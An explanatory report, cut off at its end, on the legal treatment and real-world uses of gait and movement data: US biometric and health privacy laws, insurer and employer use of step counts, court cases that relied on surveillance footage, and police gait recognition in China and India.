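The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue a company for $1,000 if it broke the Act negligently and $5,000 if it did so intentionally or recklessly. The definition of a biometric identifier in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* includes only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face, and it excludes physical descriptions such as height and weight. The Act therefore does not cover a system that recognises people only by their silhouettes or phone movements. If a system also scans their faces, the Act covers the face scans. State and local government agencies are exempt.

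Texas's biometric law has a similar list. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, but Meta still agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case about facial recognition. In 2025 Texas exempted AI systems used for security, including those that prevent or detect fraud, harassment and "any other illegal activity". The Security Industry Association welcomed the new wording in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025). Such systems no longer need to meet the law's notice and consent requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Texas and Colorado take diverging paths on biometric privacy*. Even if Texas added gait to its list, a shop could probably still use AI to recognise known thieves by their walk.

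California's Consumer Privacy Act, in the copy published by Prighter, defines biometric information to include gait patterns and "sleep, health, or exercise data that contain identifying information". This applies only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to establish someone's identity. Other parts of the Act cover disease scores, because they include inferences in a person's profile and treat information analysed about their health as sensitive. Adults mostly get a right to object. They can tell a company to stop selling their data or to limit its use of sensitive data, but the company doesn't have to ask their permission first.

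Nevada's consumer health data law also names gait, according to BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs*. The law covers information that a company uses to identify someone's health status, including by inference. It excludes information used to let people play video games, so a headset's motion data could fall outside the law if it is used only to run the game.

Colorado law doesn't name gait, but its 2024 biometric amendment covers unique "behavioral" patterns that can identify someone, which should include the way a person walks. Some of Colorado's requirements, such as its more detailed rules on deletion, go further than Illinois's, according to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026). Colorado's privacy rules also restrict inferences about health.

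| Law | Names gait? | Covers an inferred illness? | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | No | No | Yes |
| Texas biometric law | No | No | No |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes | Yes, but mostly with a right to object | Only over some data breaches |
| Colorado Privacy Act | No, but covers behavioural patterns | Yes | No |
| Nevada consumer health data law | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it to identify health status | No |
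| Washington My Health My Data Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can show a financial injury |

Washington's Act is the broadest of these. It covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that used shopping habits to work out which customers were probably pregnant. A Parkinson's score calculated from step counts would be the same kind of inference. The Act also defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving, so a company can't even calculate the score unless the customer has consented or it is providing a service the customer requested.

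The Act lists biometric data as a type of health data, so a shop that stores an embedding of someone's walk to recognise them later appears to hold health data even if it never looks for illness. Biometric data collected without consent doesn't count as publicly available, so the shop can't argue that people make their gait public by walking through a door.

It is less clear whether the Act covers false scores. Its main definition requires information that "identifies" a person's health status, and a score can't identify a disease the person doesn't have. But the clause on inferences also covers information a company uses to "associate" someone with a condition, which seems to include wrong guesses. The EU's highest court has settled the equivalent question under the GDPR, but the Washington text doesn't resolve it, so the courts will have to.

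The Act has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to government agencies, people acting in an employment context, or information covered by certain federal financial laws or state insurance privacy rules. Companies can also use health data to prevent crime, but they must prove that the exception applies. The state's older biometric law, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.375.010*, excludes video recordings and any data generated from them, so it doesn't cover silhouettes cut from security footage.

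### New laws and proposed exemptions

In May 2026 Louisiana became the twenty-second state to pass a comprehensive privacy law. These laws usually give extra protection to data that reveals a health condition or diagnosis, but in some, including Texas's 2023 law, the health provision covers only a "diagnosis". A company could argue that an app's score isn't a diagnosis, especially if the app tells users that it doesn't provide medical advice.

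Connecticut has addressed inferences more directly, with a 2026 amendment that extends the right to deletion to consumer profiles and inferences (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). A Connecticut resident who asks a fitness company to delete their data should therefore be able to have their mobility score deleted along with their step data. The amendment also creates a register of data brokers from January 2027 (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026).

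Other proposals would narrow protection. Two Illinois bills from 2025 would exclude information converted to a "mathematical representation" from the definition of a biometric identifier, according to BCLP's *US Biometric Laws and Pending Legislation Tracker*. A similar exclusion in a state that protects gait could cover embeddings and so exempt most gait recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math* reported in September 2026 that a new exemption being considered by legislatures across the country had revived debate about what counts as biometric data.

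Congress could override much of this state law. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill from April 2026, would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to IAPP's *SECURE Data Act*. Alston & Bird's *One Federal Privacy Bill to Rule Them All* explains that the bill would require consent for sensitive data, including a health "diagnosis". The bill would give people in Illinois a general privacy law but could remove Washington residents' explicit protection against health inferences.

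### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against many companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. An app company acts deceptively if it promises not to sell health data and then sells its users' mobility scores. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

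Shoppers can't avoid a model that infers disease if they don't know it exists. Proving that it injured them is harder, because an insurer may never reveal that it rejected someone because of a score. The FTC has succeeded where the harm was more visible. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

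The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first violation of Section 5, but breaking its Health Breach Notification Rule can lead to fines. The amendments in the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) clarify that the rule covers many health apps, and that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure as well as a hack. An app that sold health scores without permission might therefore have to notify every affected user. The rule doesn't ban the sale. It covers only products that can draw information from more than one source, such as a phone and a separate watch.

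In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 policy statement that had applied the breach rule to health apps. This changed little, because the 2024 amendments had already put that policy into the rule, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop (*FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*). The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives this as one of the reasons for the withdrawal. A company facing a fine could still challenge the rule in court by arguing, as a dissent on the FTC's website does, that the rule's definitions cover more apps than the underlying statute allows. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the 2024 amendments.

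The FTC's 2023 *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* sets out which uses of biometric information the FTC might consider deceptive or unfair. The statement covers "physical, biological or behavioral traits" (*FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data*, 2023) and gives gait as an example. The FTC still had it on its website in January 2026 and doesn't appear to have withdrawn it since. But Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the three commissioners who adopted it, have all left, and it creates no new legal duties because it only explains how the FTC interprets Section 5.

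In August 2026 the FTC also announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches ‘Disparate Impact’* (2026). A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. If a gait model raised three times as many false alarms for people who use walking frames as for other people, the FTC would no longer treat that difference as a violation in itself. It could still act if the developer had falsely advertised the model as equally accurate for everyone.

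How often the FTC uses these powers matters as much as their scope. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth provider Hims & Hers, alleging that the company shared customers' health information with Meta and Snap despite promising privacy. Before that, the FTC's current leadership had announced only one new privacy case under Section 5, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Both cases concern broken promises, which are easier to prove than harm from a secret inference.

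### Employers and disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts medical examinations by employers with at least 15 workers. An employer can't require one before making a job offer. After an offer, it can examine a new worker if it examines everyone entering the same type of job. Examinations of existing workers must be "job related and consistent with business necessity", with a few exceptions such as voluntary health programmes.

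The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA, applied these rules to wearables in its December 2024 fact sheet, *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws*. It gives the example of Marco, whose employer makes him wear a watch that records his vital signs and gait. Because Marco has no choice, the watch doesn't qualify as part of a voluntary health programme, and requiring it may amount to a medical examination. Employers must also keep medical data from wearables confidential and separate from other personnel files, even if they collected it legally.

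The EEOC removed the fact sheet from its website in early 2025, soon after the change of president, but Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) stresses that the ADA itself still applies. OCWR's *Wearable Technology in the Workplace* (2026), a presentation by the office that handles workplace rights in Congress, found little or no relevant case law on wearables at work. The analysis of Marco's watch is therefore a reasonable reading of the ADA, but the EEOC no longer publishes it as guidance.

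Incidental inferences are harder to classify. A warehouse camera installed to prevent theft is probably not a medical examination. If the employer later runs a Parkinson's model on the footage, that looks much more like one, because older EEOC guidance defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about a person's impairments or health. An employer that ranks workers by walking speed to measure productivity may not be seeking health information, but it could still break the ADA if the ranking screens out disabled people and walking speed has little to do with the job.

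The ADA can also protect healthy people whom a model flags as ill. It covers anyone an employer treats worse because of a perceived impairment, unless the impairment is both minor and expected to last no more than six months. If an employer fires Ben because software suggests he has Parkinson's, Ben can sue even if he is healthy.

That protection may not extend to predictions. In *Shell v. BNSF* (2019), a railway had refused to hire a man because it feared his obesity would lead to other illnesses. A federal appeals court held that regarding someone as likely to become impaired is different from regarding them as impaired now. An employer who rejected Ben over a "high risk of Parkinson's within five years" could make the same argument. Ben might reply that prodromal disease is already present. But this type of claim depends on what the employer believed, so the result could depend on whether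 the software reports a current disease or a future risk. Ben would also have to find out that the score existed before he could bring a claim.

### Genetic discrimination and insurance

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information, which mainly means genetic tests and illnesses in a person's family. It doesn't cover a disease inferred from someone's own walk. GINA would ban an employer from firing a worker because a DNA test showed a gene variant linked to Parkinson's, but it wouldn't apply if the employer inferred a similar risk from the worker's arm swing.

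Information about relatives may be an exception. If an employer learned from a video that a worker's mother had Huntington's disease, that could count as genetic information about the worker, because GINA's definition includes family medical history.

The main health insurance markets have much stronger protection. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers selling to individuals and small employers must accept applicants whatever their health, and can vary prices only by age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered. Large employers' health plans also can't charge one worker more than another because of illness. They can offer rewards for meeting health targets, generally worth up to 30% of the cost of cover, but must provide an alternative for workers who can't meet a target for medical reasons. Short-term health plans can usually take health into account.

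State law mostly governs life, disability and long-term care insurance, and it generally lets insurers refuse applicants or charge them more because of their health. The ADA leaves most such decisions to the states, and GINA doesn't cover these types of insurance. State rules against unfair discrimination usually require price differences to reflect expected costs. A test that is usually wrong about individuals could still meet that standard, as the earlier insurance example showed.

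### One sale in two states

Suppose a free fitness app reads the motion sensors in Anna's phone, calculates a weekly "mobility score" and sells the score and her email address to a data broker. The app has no connection to a clinic or health plan, so HIPAA doesn't apply.

If Anna lives in Illinois, the state's law against companies profiting from biometric identifiers doesn't help her, because its list of identifiers doesn't include walking patterns. Illinois also had no comprehensive privacy law when Louisiana joined the 22 states that did. Anna would have to rely mainly on laws against deception. If the app promised not to sell her data and then sold it, the FTC or the state attorney general could sue. Anna could also sue under the state's consumer fraud law, but she would have to show an actual loss.

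The FTC's breach rule might apply in Illinois too, if the app could also take data from a watch. The company would then have to notify Anna if it sold the score without her authorisation. The sale would probably be legal if the app had clearly described it and she had agreed to it. A vague sentence in a long privacy policy would be easier to challenge. Lawsuits over insurers' collection of phone motion data involve similar disputes about consent.

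If Anna lives in Washington, the score is very likely consumer health data. The app can calculate it without separate consent if she has asked for a weekly report on her walking, but selling it isn't necessary for that report. Before the sale, she must sign an authorisation that names the buyer, describes the data and explains how the buyer will use it. The authorisation expires after a year, and the app can't make her sign it as a condition of using the service.

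Anna can also ask the app to delete the score. The app must then tell the broker, which must delete its copy. The Act is less clear about a score the broker has already resold. It bans "any person" from selling health data without authorisation, but it also requires the form to state that the buyer may disclose the data again and that the Act's protection may no longer apply.

If the app sold the score without Anna's signature, both she and the attorney general could sue. Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* notes that her right to sue comes from the state's Consumer Protection Act. That law requires an injury to a person's "business or property", so a higher insurance premium might qualify, but distress alone wouldn't.

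Other laws can apply depending on who buys the score. A 2024 federal law bans data brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans, including health and biometric data, to foreign adversaries or companies they control. The FTC reminded 13 brokers of this in February 2026, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates* (2026). If the broker sold the score to a life insurer for assessing applicants, the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply. The insurer would then have to tell Anna if it rejected her because of the score, and she could dispute the score's accuracy. But Washington's Act exempts information governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so she might lose her right to refuse the sale.

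## Could insurers and employers use movement data against people, and have they?

Insurers and employers use movement data to contest injury claims. Courts have ordered claimants to hand over step counts and have admitted secretly filmed video of them walking. Some life insurers reward customers who share activity data, and actuarial studies suggest that step counts could help insurers decide whom to cover and at what price. But there is no confirmed case of an insurer or employer inferring an undiagnosed disease from someone's gait.

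The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that insurers and employers have never used movement data against people, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a score existed. But claims that they have done so are still speculation.

### Rewards for walking

Rewarding customers for physical activity is an established practice in life insurance. The best-known scheme, Vitality, began at the South African insurer Discovery. In 2018 the US insurer John Hancock announced that it would include a version in all its life policies. Customers earn points for recorded exercise and other healthy behaviour, such as having check-ups. In the fuller version, points can earn them gift cards, a discounted Apple Watch and a lower premium. Sharing tracker data is voluntary.

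Some evidence suggests that the rewards work. In a 2018 study that Vitality commissioned, RAND Europe found that members who took an Apple Watch, and paid more for it if they exercised less, recorded about a third more active days than members with the ordinary rewards. Because the Apple Watch members had chosen the offer, their motivation may explain part of the difference.

A discount for some customers can mean a higher price for others. Suppose half of an insurer's customers earn 15% off and its claims stay the same. To collect as much money as before, the insurer would have to raise the standard premium by about 8% (1 ÷ 0.925 = 1.081), and customers without the discount would pay the full increase. The insurer might not need this increase if the extra exercise reduced claims.

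### What step counts tell a life insurer

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have tested whether steps predict death. Munich Re's *Stratifying Mortality Risk Using Physical Activity as Measured by Wearable Sensors*, published in 2018, analysed data on 14,192 Americans who had worn an accelerometer on the hip for at least a week. Over an average of 20 years, 4,909 of them died. Adjusted for age and sex, mortality was more than three times as high among sedentary people as among active ones. The study shows only that insurers could use movement data to predict mortality, because its data came from medical research rather than from insurance customers.

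A later study used wrist data from 58,631 UK Biobank participants, 837 of whom died. The researchers had chosen people healthy enough to resemble insurance customers. In Munich Re's *Next-gen data sources in life underwriting*, which reports the results, mortality was more than four times as high among people who took up to 5,000 steps a day as among those who took at least 15,000. Steps also separated people in ways that standard medical criteria would miss:

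| More active group | Less active group (under 5,000 steps) | Mortality of the more active group |
|---|---|---|
| Obese, at least 7,000 steps | Normal weight | 40% lower |
| Pre-diabetic, at least 7,000 steps | Normal blood sugar | 60% lower |
| Smokers, at least 7,000 steps | Former smokers and people who never smoked | Lower |
| Too unhealthy for the main group, at least 10,000 steps | Healthy enough for the main group | Slightly lower |

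These measured differences between groups don't show that walking more would save anyone's life. Munich Re describes the "benefit" of increasing one's steps, although the study compared different people and did not have anyone walk more. The result for smokers is also disputed. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2019) reports that physically active smokers have worse mortality, on average, than the least active non-smokers. The two sources may define activity differently.

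Klarity, the British analytics firm that worked with Munich Re, also tested whether step counts could replace laboratory tests. It compared two models that used people's basic details and medical history, one with lab results added and the other with step counts. Each model sorted people into five risk classes. Mortality in the safest class was 56.4% of the average when the model used step counts and 75.6% when it used lab results, so step counts were better for identifying the healthiest applicants. Munich Re thought lab results would be more useful for finding the most seriously ill.

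That comparison is less certain than it looks. Klarity tested its models on a fifth of its data, which would include only about 170 deaths if the data covered the same 58,631 people. Munich Re did not have access to the models. The participants had no reason to lie about their health, whereas some insurance applicants do. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Klarity sells health analytics and Munich Re offers to help insurers set up such programmes.

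Insurers do not yet seem to use step data this way on any scale. Munich Re cites surveys in which US life insurers were assessing wearable data but were "not yet ready to adopt" it for deciding on applications. Klarity's chief executive, Will Cooper, told Claims Journal (2025) that insurers "are now able to better stratify risk", but he was describing what the data makes possible. Insurers may not even need a sensor, since the reinsurer RGA found that people's own descriptions of their walking pace also predict mortality.

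An insurer that sets prices by step count could charge people more for an illness that nobody has diagnosed. In Munich Re's 2018 study, sedentary people aged 20 to 50 had more than five times the expected relative mortality. The company attributed this partly to small numbers and partly to "other health issues" that inactivity at that age might indicate. Acquah and colleagues regard low step counts as an early sign of Parkinson's. An insurer that charged inactive people more would therefore charge some people with early Parkinson's more, even without running a model to detect the disease. This follows from the measured associations, but nobody has documented it happening to a customer.

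### How phone data reached a car insurer

Insurers may be able to get motion data from apps their customers already use, without asking the customers for it. In January 2025 Texas sued Allstate, a large car insurer, and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had collected data this way to score people's driving. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) sets out the state's claims. Arity allegedly paid developers millions of dollars to put its tracking code in apps such as Life360 and Fuel Rewards, and preferred apps that already used location so that people wouldn't notice the extra collection. The code allegedly captured data every 15 seconds or less, and the resulting database allegedly covered more than 45 million Americans.

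Texas also alleges that Allstate used the data to set its own prices and sold it to other car insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025). Allstate has said that Arity obtains people's consent and complies with the law. No court has decided who is right, and the case concerns driving, not health.

In April 2025 a Texas judge dismissed the state's suit on the preliminary ground that neither company had strong enough ties to Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). An appeal court heard arguments about Arity in May 2026 and seemed divided, Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reported. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

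A separate class action in Chicago has progressed further. In March 2026 Judge Jeremy Daniel dismissed the drivers' computer hacking claims but allowed their wiretapping, credit reporting, consumer protection and privacy claims to proceed, according to National Law Review's *MASSIVE WIN FOR PLAINTIFFS* (2026). He has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. He held that the drivers can't challenge regulator-approved rates, so even if they win, they may not recover the higher premiums they say they paid. They can still seek damages in amounts set by statute.

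The dispute is partly about what people thought they had agreed to. Life360 asked for access to motion sensors as well as location, and told users that it might share their location for purposes such as research, advertising and analytics. Holland (2026), in *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*, reports that at this early stage the judge interpreted such warnings in the drivers' favour, as not covering insurance prices. An app that sold walking data to a life insurer could face the same objection, although this is speculative.

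The drivers also say that Arity's software couldn't tell whether a phone's owner was driving. It allegedly recorded bus, taxi and roller coaster rides as the owner's driving. The judge held that giving insurers such data without this context could be misleading. A health score could plausibly go wrong in a similar way, for example if someone lent their phone to a grandparent and the grandparent's gait was recorded as the owner's.

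The same route could in principle carry gait data. Accardi, in *Allstate Allegedly Sold Driver Data To Other Insurance Companies*, lists accelerometer and gyroscope readings among the data that Texas says Arity collected. A location every 15 seconds wouldn't show how someone walks, but accelerometer readings could if a company kept enough of them recorded while the person was walking. Texas is not reported to have alleged that Arity used the readings to study gait.

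### Step counts in injury claims

Step counts have been part of injury disputes for more than a decade, and both claimants and defendants have offered them as evidence. Wearables Insider (2014) described an early documented case in Canada, in which lawyers planned to use their client's Fitbit data to support her claim that an accident had made her less active.

Defendants now ask for the same data to challenge claims. In *Bartis v. Biomet, Inc. et al* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, Guan Hollins was suing the maker of his artificial hip over lasting pain and lack of mobility. He had said both that he had difficulty walking and that he could walk more than a mile without pain. The judge ordered him to hand over all step counts since he began wearing his Fitbit, but let him remove heart rate, sleep and location data. Hollins objected that the device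 was unreliable, but the judge said the company could still see the data and that its reliability affected how much weight it deserved.

Other courts have refused such requests. In *Spoljaric v Savarese* (2020), heard in the New York Supreme Court, Suffolk County, a driver wanted an injured man's Fitbit records because the man had lost 50 pounds since their accident. The judge refused, calling the request a "fishing expedition" and noting that diet matters more than exercise for weight loss and that the man mostly used the Fitbit to tell the time. Sidley (2022) describes a federal court in Florida that refused a request for phone health data because the burden of collecting it outweighed its reliability and likely usefulness.

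Employers have obtained movement data in this way too. In December 2024 a magistrate judge in North Dakota said she would order a BNSF railway worker to produce hiking-app records in her injury claim against the company, according to eDiscovery Today's *Produce Hiking Data Available on onX Account, Says Court* (2025). The order required safeguards to protect the data. Such records can show how far someone went, but not how much pain they were in.

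### Hidden cameras and a disputed limp

British defendants have long filmed claimants in secret, and in two High Court cases from 2026, employers used footage of how people walked. In *Uchechukwu Atuanya v Ministry of Defence* (2026), a former soldier had at one stage sought about £376,000 for a cold injury suffered in the army. Investigators for the ministry filmed him in March 2024. He walked slowly and limped on a Friday, when he saw two medical experts, but mostly walked normally and at a good pace the next day, when he visited a friend.

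Two medical experts, one from each side, found no physical explanation for the change, but the judge thought a psychiatric cause more likely than a faked limp. The appointments had forced the man to relive painful experiences, and by Saturday he had slept well and was looking forward to seeing his friend and his sister. The judge did find him dishonest about his sensitivity to cold. "I can see what the Claimant was wearing," he wrote, and the man had worn a hat and gloves to an appointment but only a T-shirt in similar weather the next day.

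The case is an example of gait video being used, and it also shows the method's limits. A model given only Friday's footage might have classified the man as having a walking disorder, and one given only Saturday's might have classified him as healthy. The judge had both days' footage, years of medical records and evidence from several experts. He also mentioned an earlier claimant, in *Elgamel v Westminster*, who limped in front of an expert but not on secret video from the same day. The court did not find that man dishonest, because he genuinely believed what he had said about his condition.

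The other case, the High Court's *Kerry Middleton v Carnival PLC t/a P&O Cruises* (2026), concerned a cruise company manager who slipped on a wet floor at work and later developed a neurological disorder. She was claiming about £10 million. Her employer's investigators filmed her from the road through her kitchen window. The company says the footage shows her walking freely on a day when her diary recorded that she couldn't walk. The judge admitted the footage as evidence without deciding what it showed, and held that filming into her kitchen was not enough reason to exclude it.

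Surveillance can also expose a false claim. *Successful application for summary judgment in exaggerated claim* (Brown and Court, 2026) describes a man who arrived at a medical examination in a wheelchair and said he could barely stand or walk for a few minutes. After the insurer disclosed its surveillance evidence, it won without a full trial, which the lawyers say saved £1 million. This is another documented use, though the account comes from a law firm that promotes the result.

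In all these disputes, the defendant wants to show that someone is healthier than they say, whereas a life insurer setting a price would look for signs that a customer is less healthy. In theory, a person with a variable illness might pay more for life cover because they walk little on average, then lose an injury claim because of one active Saturday. There is no documented case of both happening to the same person.

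### Sensors and cameras at work

Employers already collect activity data through workplace wellness programmes. Some offer smartwatches through their benefit plans, according to JD Supra's *The EEOC and Wearable Tech*. Anil Aswani, one of Na's co-authors, told MedCity News that a wellness programme shouldn't need very detailed data, since combined figures for the whole workforce would be enough to set insurance premiums. He and his colleagues warned that workers could be re-identified, but this remains hypothetical.

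A worker's decision not to join a wellness programme may also indicate higher medical costs. In the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, researchers randomly offered a programme to some of nearly 5,000 university employees. It had little effect on their health or medical spending in the first year. But the employees who chose to take part already had lower medical costs than those who declined, so an employer could use such a programme to attract and keep healthier staff. The study does not document an employer doing this, and the programme did not depend on motion data.

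Other employers require workers to wear sensors for safety or productivity. *Wearable Technologies in the Workplace May Implicate Nondiscrimination Laws* (National Law Review, 2025) lists warehousing, package delivery, construction, manufacturing and healthcare as the industries most likely to use them. A sensor on the belt or back can estimate how far a worker bends and twists, and some devices vibrate after a risky lift. The stated purpose is usually to prevent injuries.

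Camera systems do much the same from video. They estimate the positions of a worker's joints, as some gait systems do, and convert the joint angles into an ergonomic score. One common scale, the Rapid Entire Body Assessment, runs from 1 to 15 and accounts for posture, load, grip and repetition. An upright trunk gets 1 point, a trunk bent forward by 20 to 60 degrees gets 3, and one bent further gets 4. Twisting adds another point. Software that calculates such scores is on sale. A high score indicates a strenuous posture, but doesn't mean the worker is ill or will be injured.

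### How a safety score could become a health score

Ergonomists developed these scales to find badly designed jobs. If everyone who takes boxes from a certain shelf gets a high score, the employer can raise the shelf. The scores reveal more about health when an employer compares workers who do the same job, because the differences then come from a mixture of height, habit, training, tiredness and physical condition rather than from the shelf.

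Suppose Ben has an arthritic knee that he hasn't mentioned to anyone. To avoid squatting, he bends his back 65 degrees to reach a box, while his colleagues bend theirs 40, so he gets a higher risk score on every shift. His manager might give him lighter work with fewer hours, or dismiss him for repeatedly failing to lift safely. If Ben were an applicant on a trial shift, the employer might hire somebody else. The employer could do any of this without knowing about the knee, and his file would contain only safety reasons. There is no confirmed case of a posture score leading to a dismissal in this way.

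The employer may have good reason to act on the score, because Ben could be at real risk of hurting his back and moving him to another task might protect him. Raising the shelf for everyone could also fix the problem, without the employer learning anything about his health. In another scenario that is only plausible, an employer that stored scores for years could look for workers whose movements were getting worse, which would come closer to screening them for disease.

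Regulators have mostly warned about wearables at work rather than found that employers misused them. The EEOC said, in guidance it has since removed, that employers may not single out workers for monitoring because of a protected characteristic or because they have complained of discrimination. Manatt's *EEOC Weighs In On Wearables* adds that an employer may have to make exceptions for disability, pregnancy or religion. A worker whose medical condition lowers their lifting score might need an exception, but would probably have to disclose the condition to get it.

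In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 61% of US adults opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements. The survey did not measure how often such tracking harms anyone.

### Is it fair to price people by how they move?

Insurers argue that people should pay according to their risk. If everyone pays the same, those who expect to claim have more reason to buy cover, and the price rises for everyone else. Step data could also help some people insurers now turn away. In the UK Biobank data, very active people who were too unhealthy for the main group had slightly lower mortality than inactive people in that group. Munich Re therefore suggests that insurers could cover more people near their current limits for acceptance. The data supports that suggestion, but it isn't evidence that insurers have widened their cover.

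The main objection is that people who can't walk much would pay more. Munich Re's own 2018 study acknowledges that these programmes could penalise people who lack time for exercise. Step counts also leave out swimming and cycling, as the Society of Actuaries points out, and wheelchair users may record hardly any steps. Measurement errors could make this worse. Özel and colleagues found that watches can miss many of the steps of people who push a rolling walker, so a fairly active person who uses a walker could be placed in Munich Re's highest-risk group, though any effect of this error on premiums is hypothetical.

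Much of the disagreement depends on why a person's step count is low. It can reflect a choice, in which case charging more for it resembles charging smokers more, but it can also reflect arthritis, a second job or early Parkinson's, which the customer can do little about. An insurer can't tell which from the count alone. Insurers could reply that they already charge more for illnesses people didn't choose, and that step counts only make this accepted practice more precise. Critics could answer that applicants usually know about the conditions they declare on a form, but not about an illness that so far shows only in their movements.

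Making data sharing voluntary may not solve the problem, because an insurer can take refusal as a sign that someone will cost more. Suppose an insurer has four equal-sized groups of customers who will cost it £100, £200, £300 and £400 a year, and charges everyone the average of £250. It then offers to price people by their step data. The two cheapest groups share their data and pay less. The insurer now has to charge the others £350 on average, so the £300 group would also pay less by sharing. Anyone who still refuses pays £400, including a healthy person who values privacy.

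This argument is theoretical, and real markets may not go that far. Some healthy people don't own a tracker or don't want an insurer to see where and when they walk. The more of them refuse, the less an insurer can infer from a refusal. If half of each of the three cheaper groups in the example kept their data private, the people who refused would cost £280 on average, only £30 more than the average customer.

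## How do states use gait recognition, and could they use it to infer health?

Chinese police use software to identify people by their walk, and Indian police say gait analysis has helped them find a suspect. British courts also accept gait evidence, but from people who compare recordings by eye. No state is known to have run software on public cameras to infer disease from how people move. Officials sometimes judge health from movement without such software. For example, a US defence researcher analysed Vladimir Putin's walk, and investigators film people who claim disability benefits.

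### Chinese police and Watrix

Police were already using gait recognition on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai, according to a 2018 Associated Press story in the Taipei Times. ITPro's *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners* adds that they used it to spot jaywalkers and, along with other methods, to track down suspects. The supplier was Watrix, the Beijing company linked to several of the gait studies described earlier.

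Most claims about the system's accuracy come from Watrix. Its chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, said it could recognise people from up to 50 metres away, even with their backs turned or faces covered. He told China Daily that it could search an hour of video in ten minutes with 94% accuracy. The newspaper reported that the system had undergone more than 1,000 hours of police testing and played a role in more than 20 cases. Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round* later described tests in Chongqing and a claimed accuracy of up to 96%. These percentages mean little without the number of people in the database and the time between recordings.

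Chinese police have continued to invest in gait recognition, though there is no reliable public count of how many forces use it in 2026. A forensic standard, *GA/T 2185-2024*, sets out how to record people's gait. China's Ministry of Public Security also funded *Gait recognition algorithm based on 3D-CNN and integrated Transformer* (Li, Dai and Yan, 2025), a study done at a police university.

### How a city-wide search would work

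The most detailed public description of a police gait search is a consultation draft, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Gait retrieval technical requirements for public video and image*. Beijing's police proposed the standard and helped to write it, as did Watrix. An example in the draft works like this:

1. An officer supplies a clip of the target that shows at least two full gait cycles. The officer can add a photograph of the face or a description, down to the colour of an umbrella.
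2. Starting from the time and place of that clip, the software searches footage from cameras within a set distance.
3. It adds good new clips of the target to its sample, moves the centre of the search to the latest sighting and repeats the search.
4. When it finds no more sightings nearby, it searches every connected camera. A new sighting anywhere starts another local search.
5. It sorts the sightings by time to reconstruct the target's route.

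Adding new clips should help the software recognise the target from other angles, but it could also make a mistake worse. If the software mistook Ben for Anna in the third step, his clips would enter her sample and later searches would be partly for him.

The draft requires the right person to rank first in at least 80% of searches among 100,000 people, and in at least 70% among a million. These targets are ambitious, since the best published systems reach about 85% on a public test with 6,000 people. The draft sets no minimum time between the recordings being compared, although accuracy falls sharply when they are months apart.

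Police would keep the video for at least 90 days and, preferably, the gait features permanently. The same database would hold features of people's faces, so a clear view of someone's face on one camera could help police identify them by their walk on another.

### Gait analysis by Indian police

In October 2026, police in the Indian city of Nagpur arrested a man suspected of attacking an 82-year-old woman in her home. They had reviewed footage from more than 80 cameras and identified him by his walk, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026). Police said he often changed his clothes or disguised himself to avoid recognition.

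The newspaper says "AI tools" aided the gait analysis but doesn't name them. Software may have compared the man's walk with stored recordings, or only found clips for officers to compare by eye. The account comes from the police, and an arrest doesn't show that they identified the right man.

Police in Pune planned a more limited comparison in a murder case in 2026. A camera had filmed someone wearing a hood on a hot day, apparently following a couple before the man fell from a cliff. Biometric Update's *Indian police turn to gait biometrics in high-profile murder investigation* reported that officers already had a suspect and wanted to compare his walk with the hooded person's. A lawyer for his co-accused objected that a resemblance could not prove that the suspect was the person in the video. A former Delhi police officer agreed that gait alone was not conclusive, but said it could strengthen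 a case that had other evidence.

### Comparing two walks by eye

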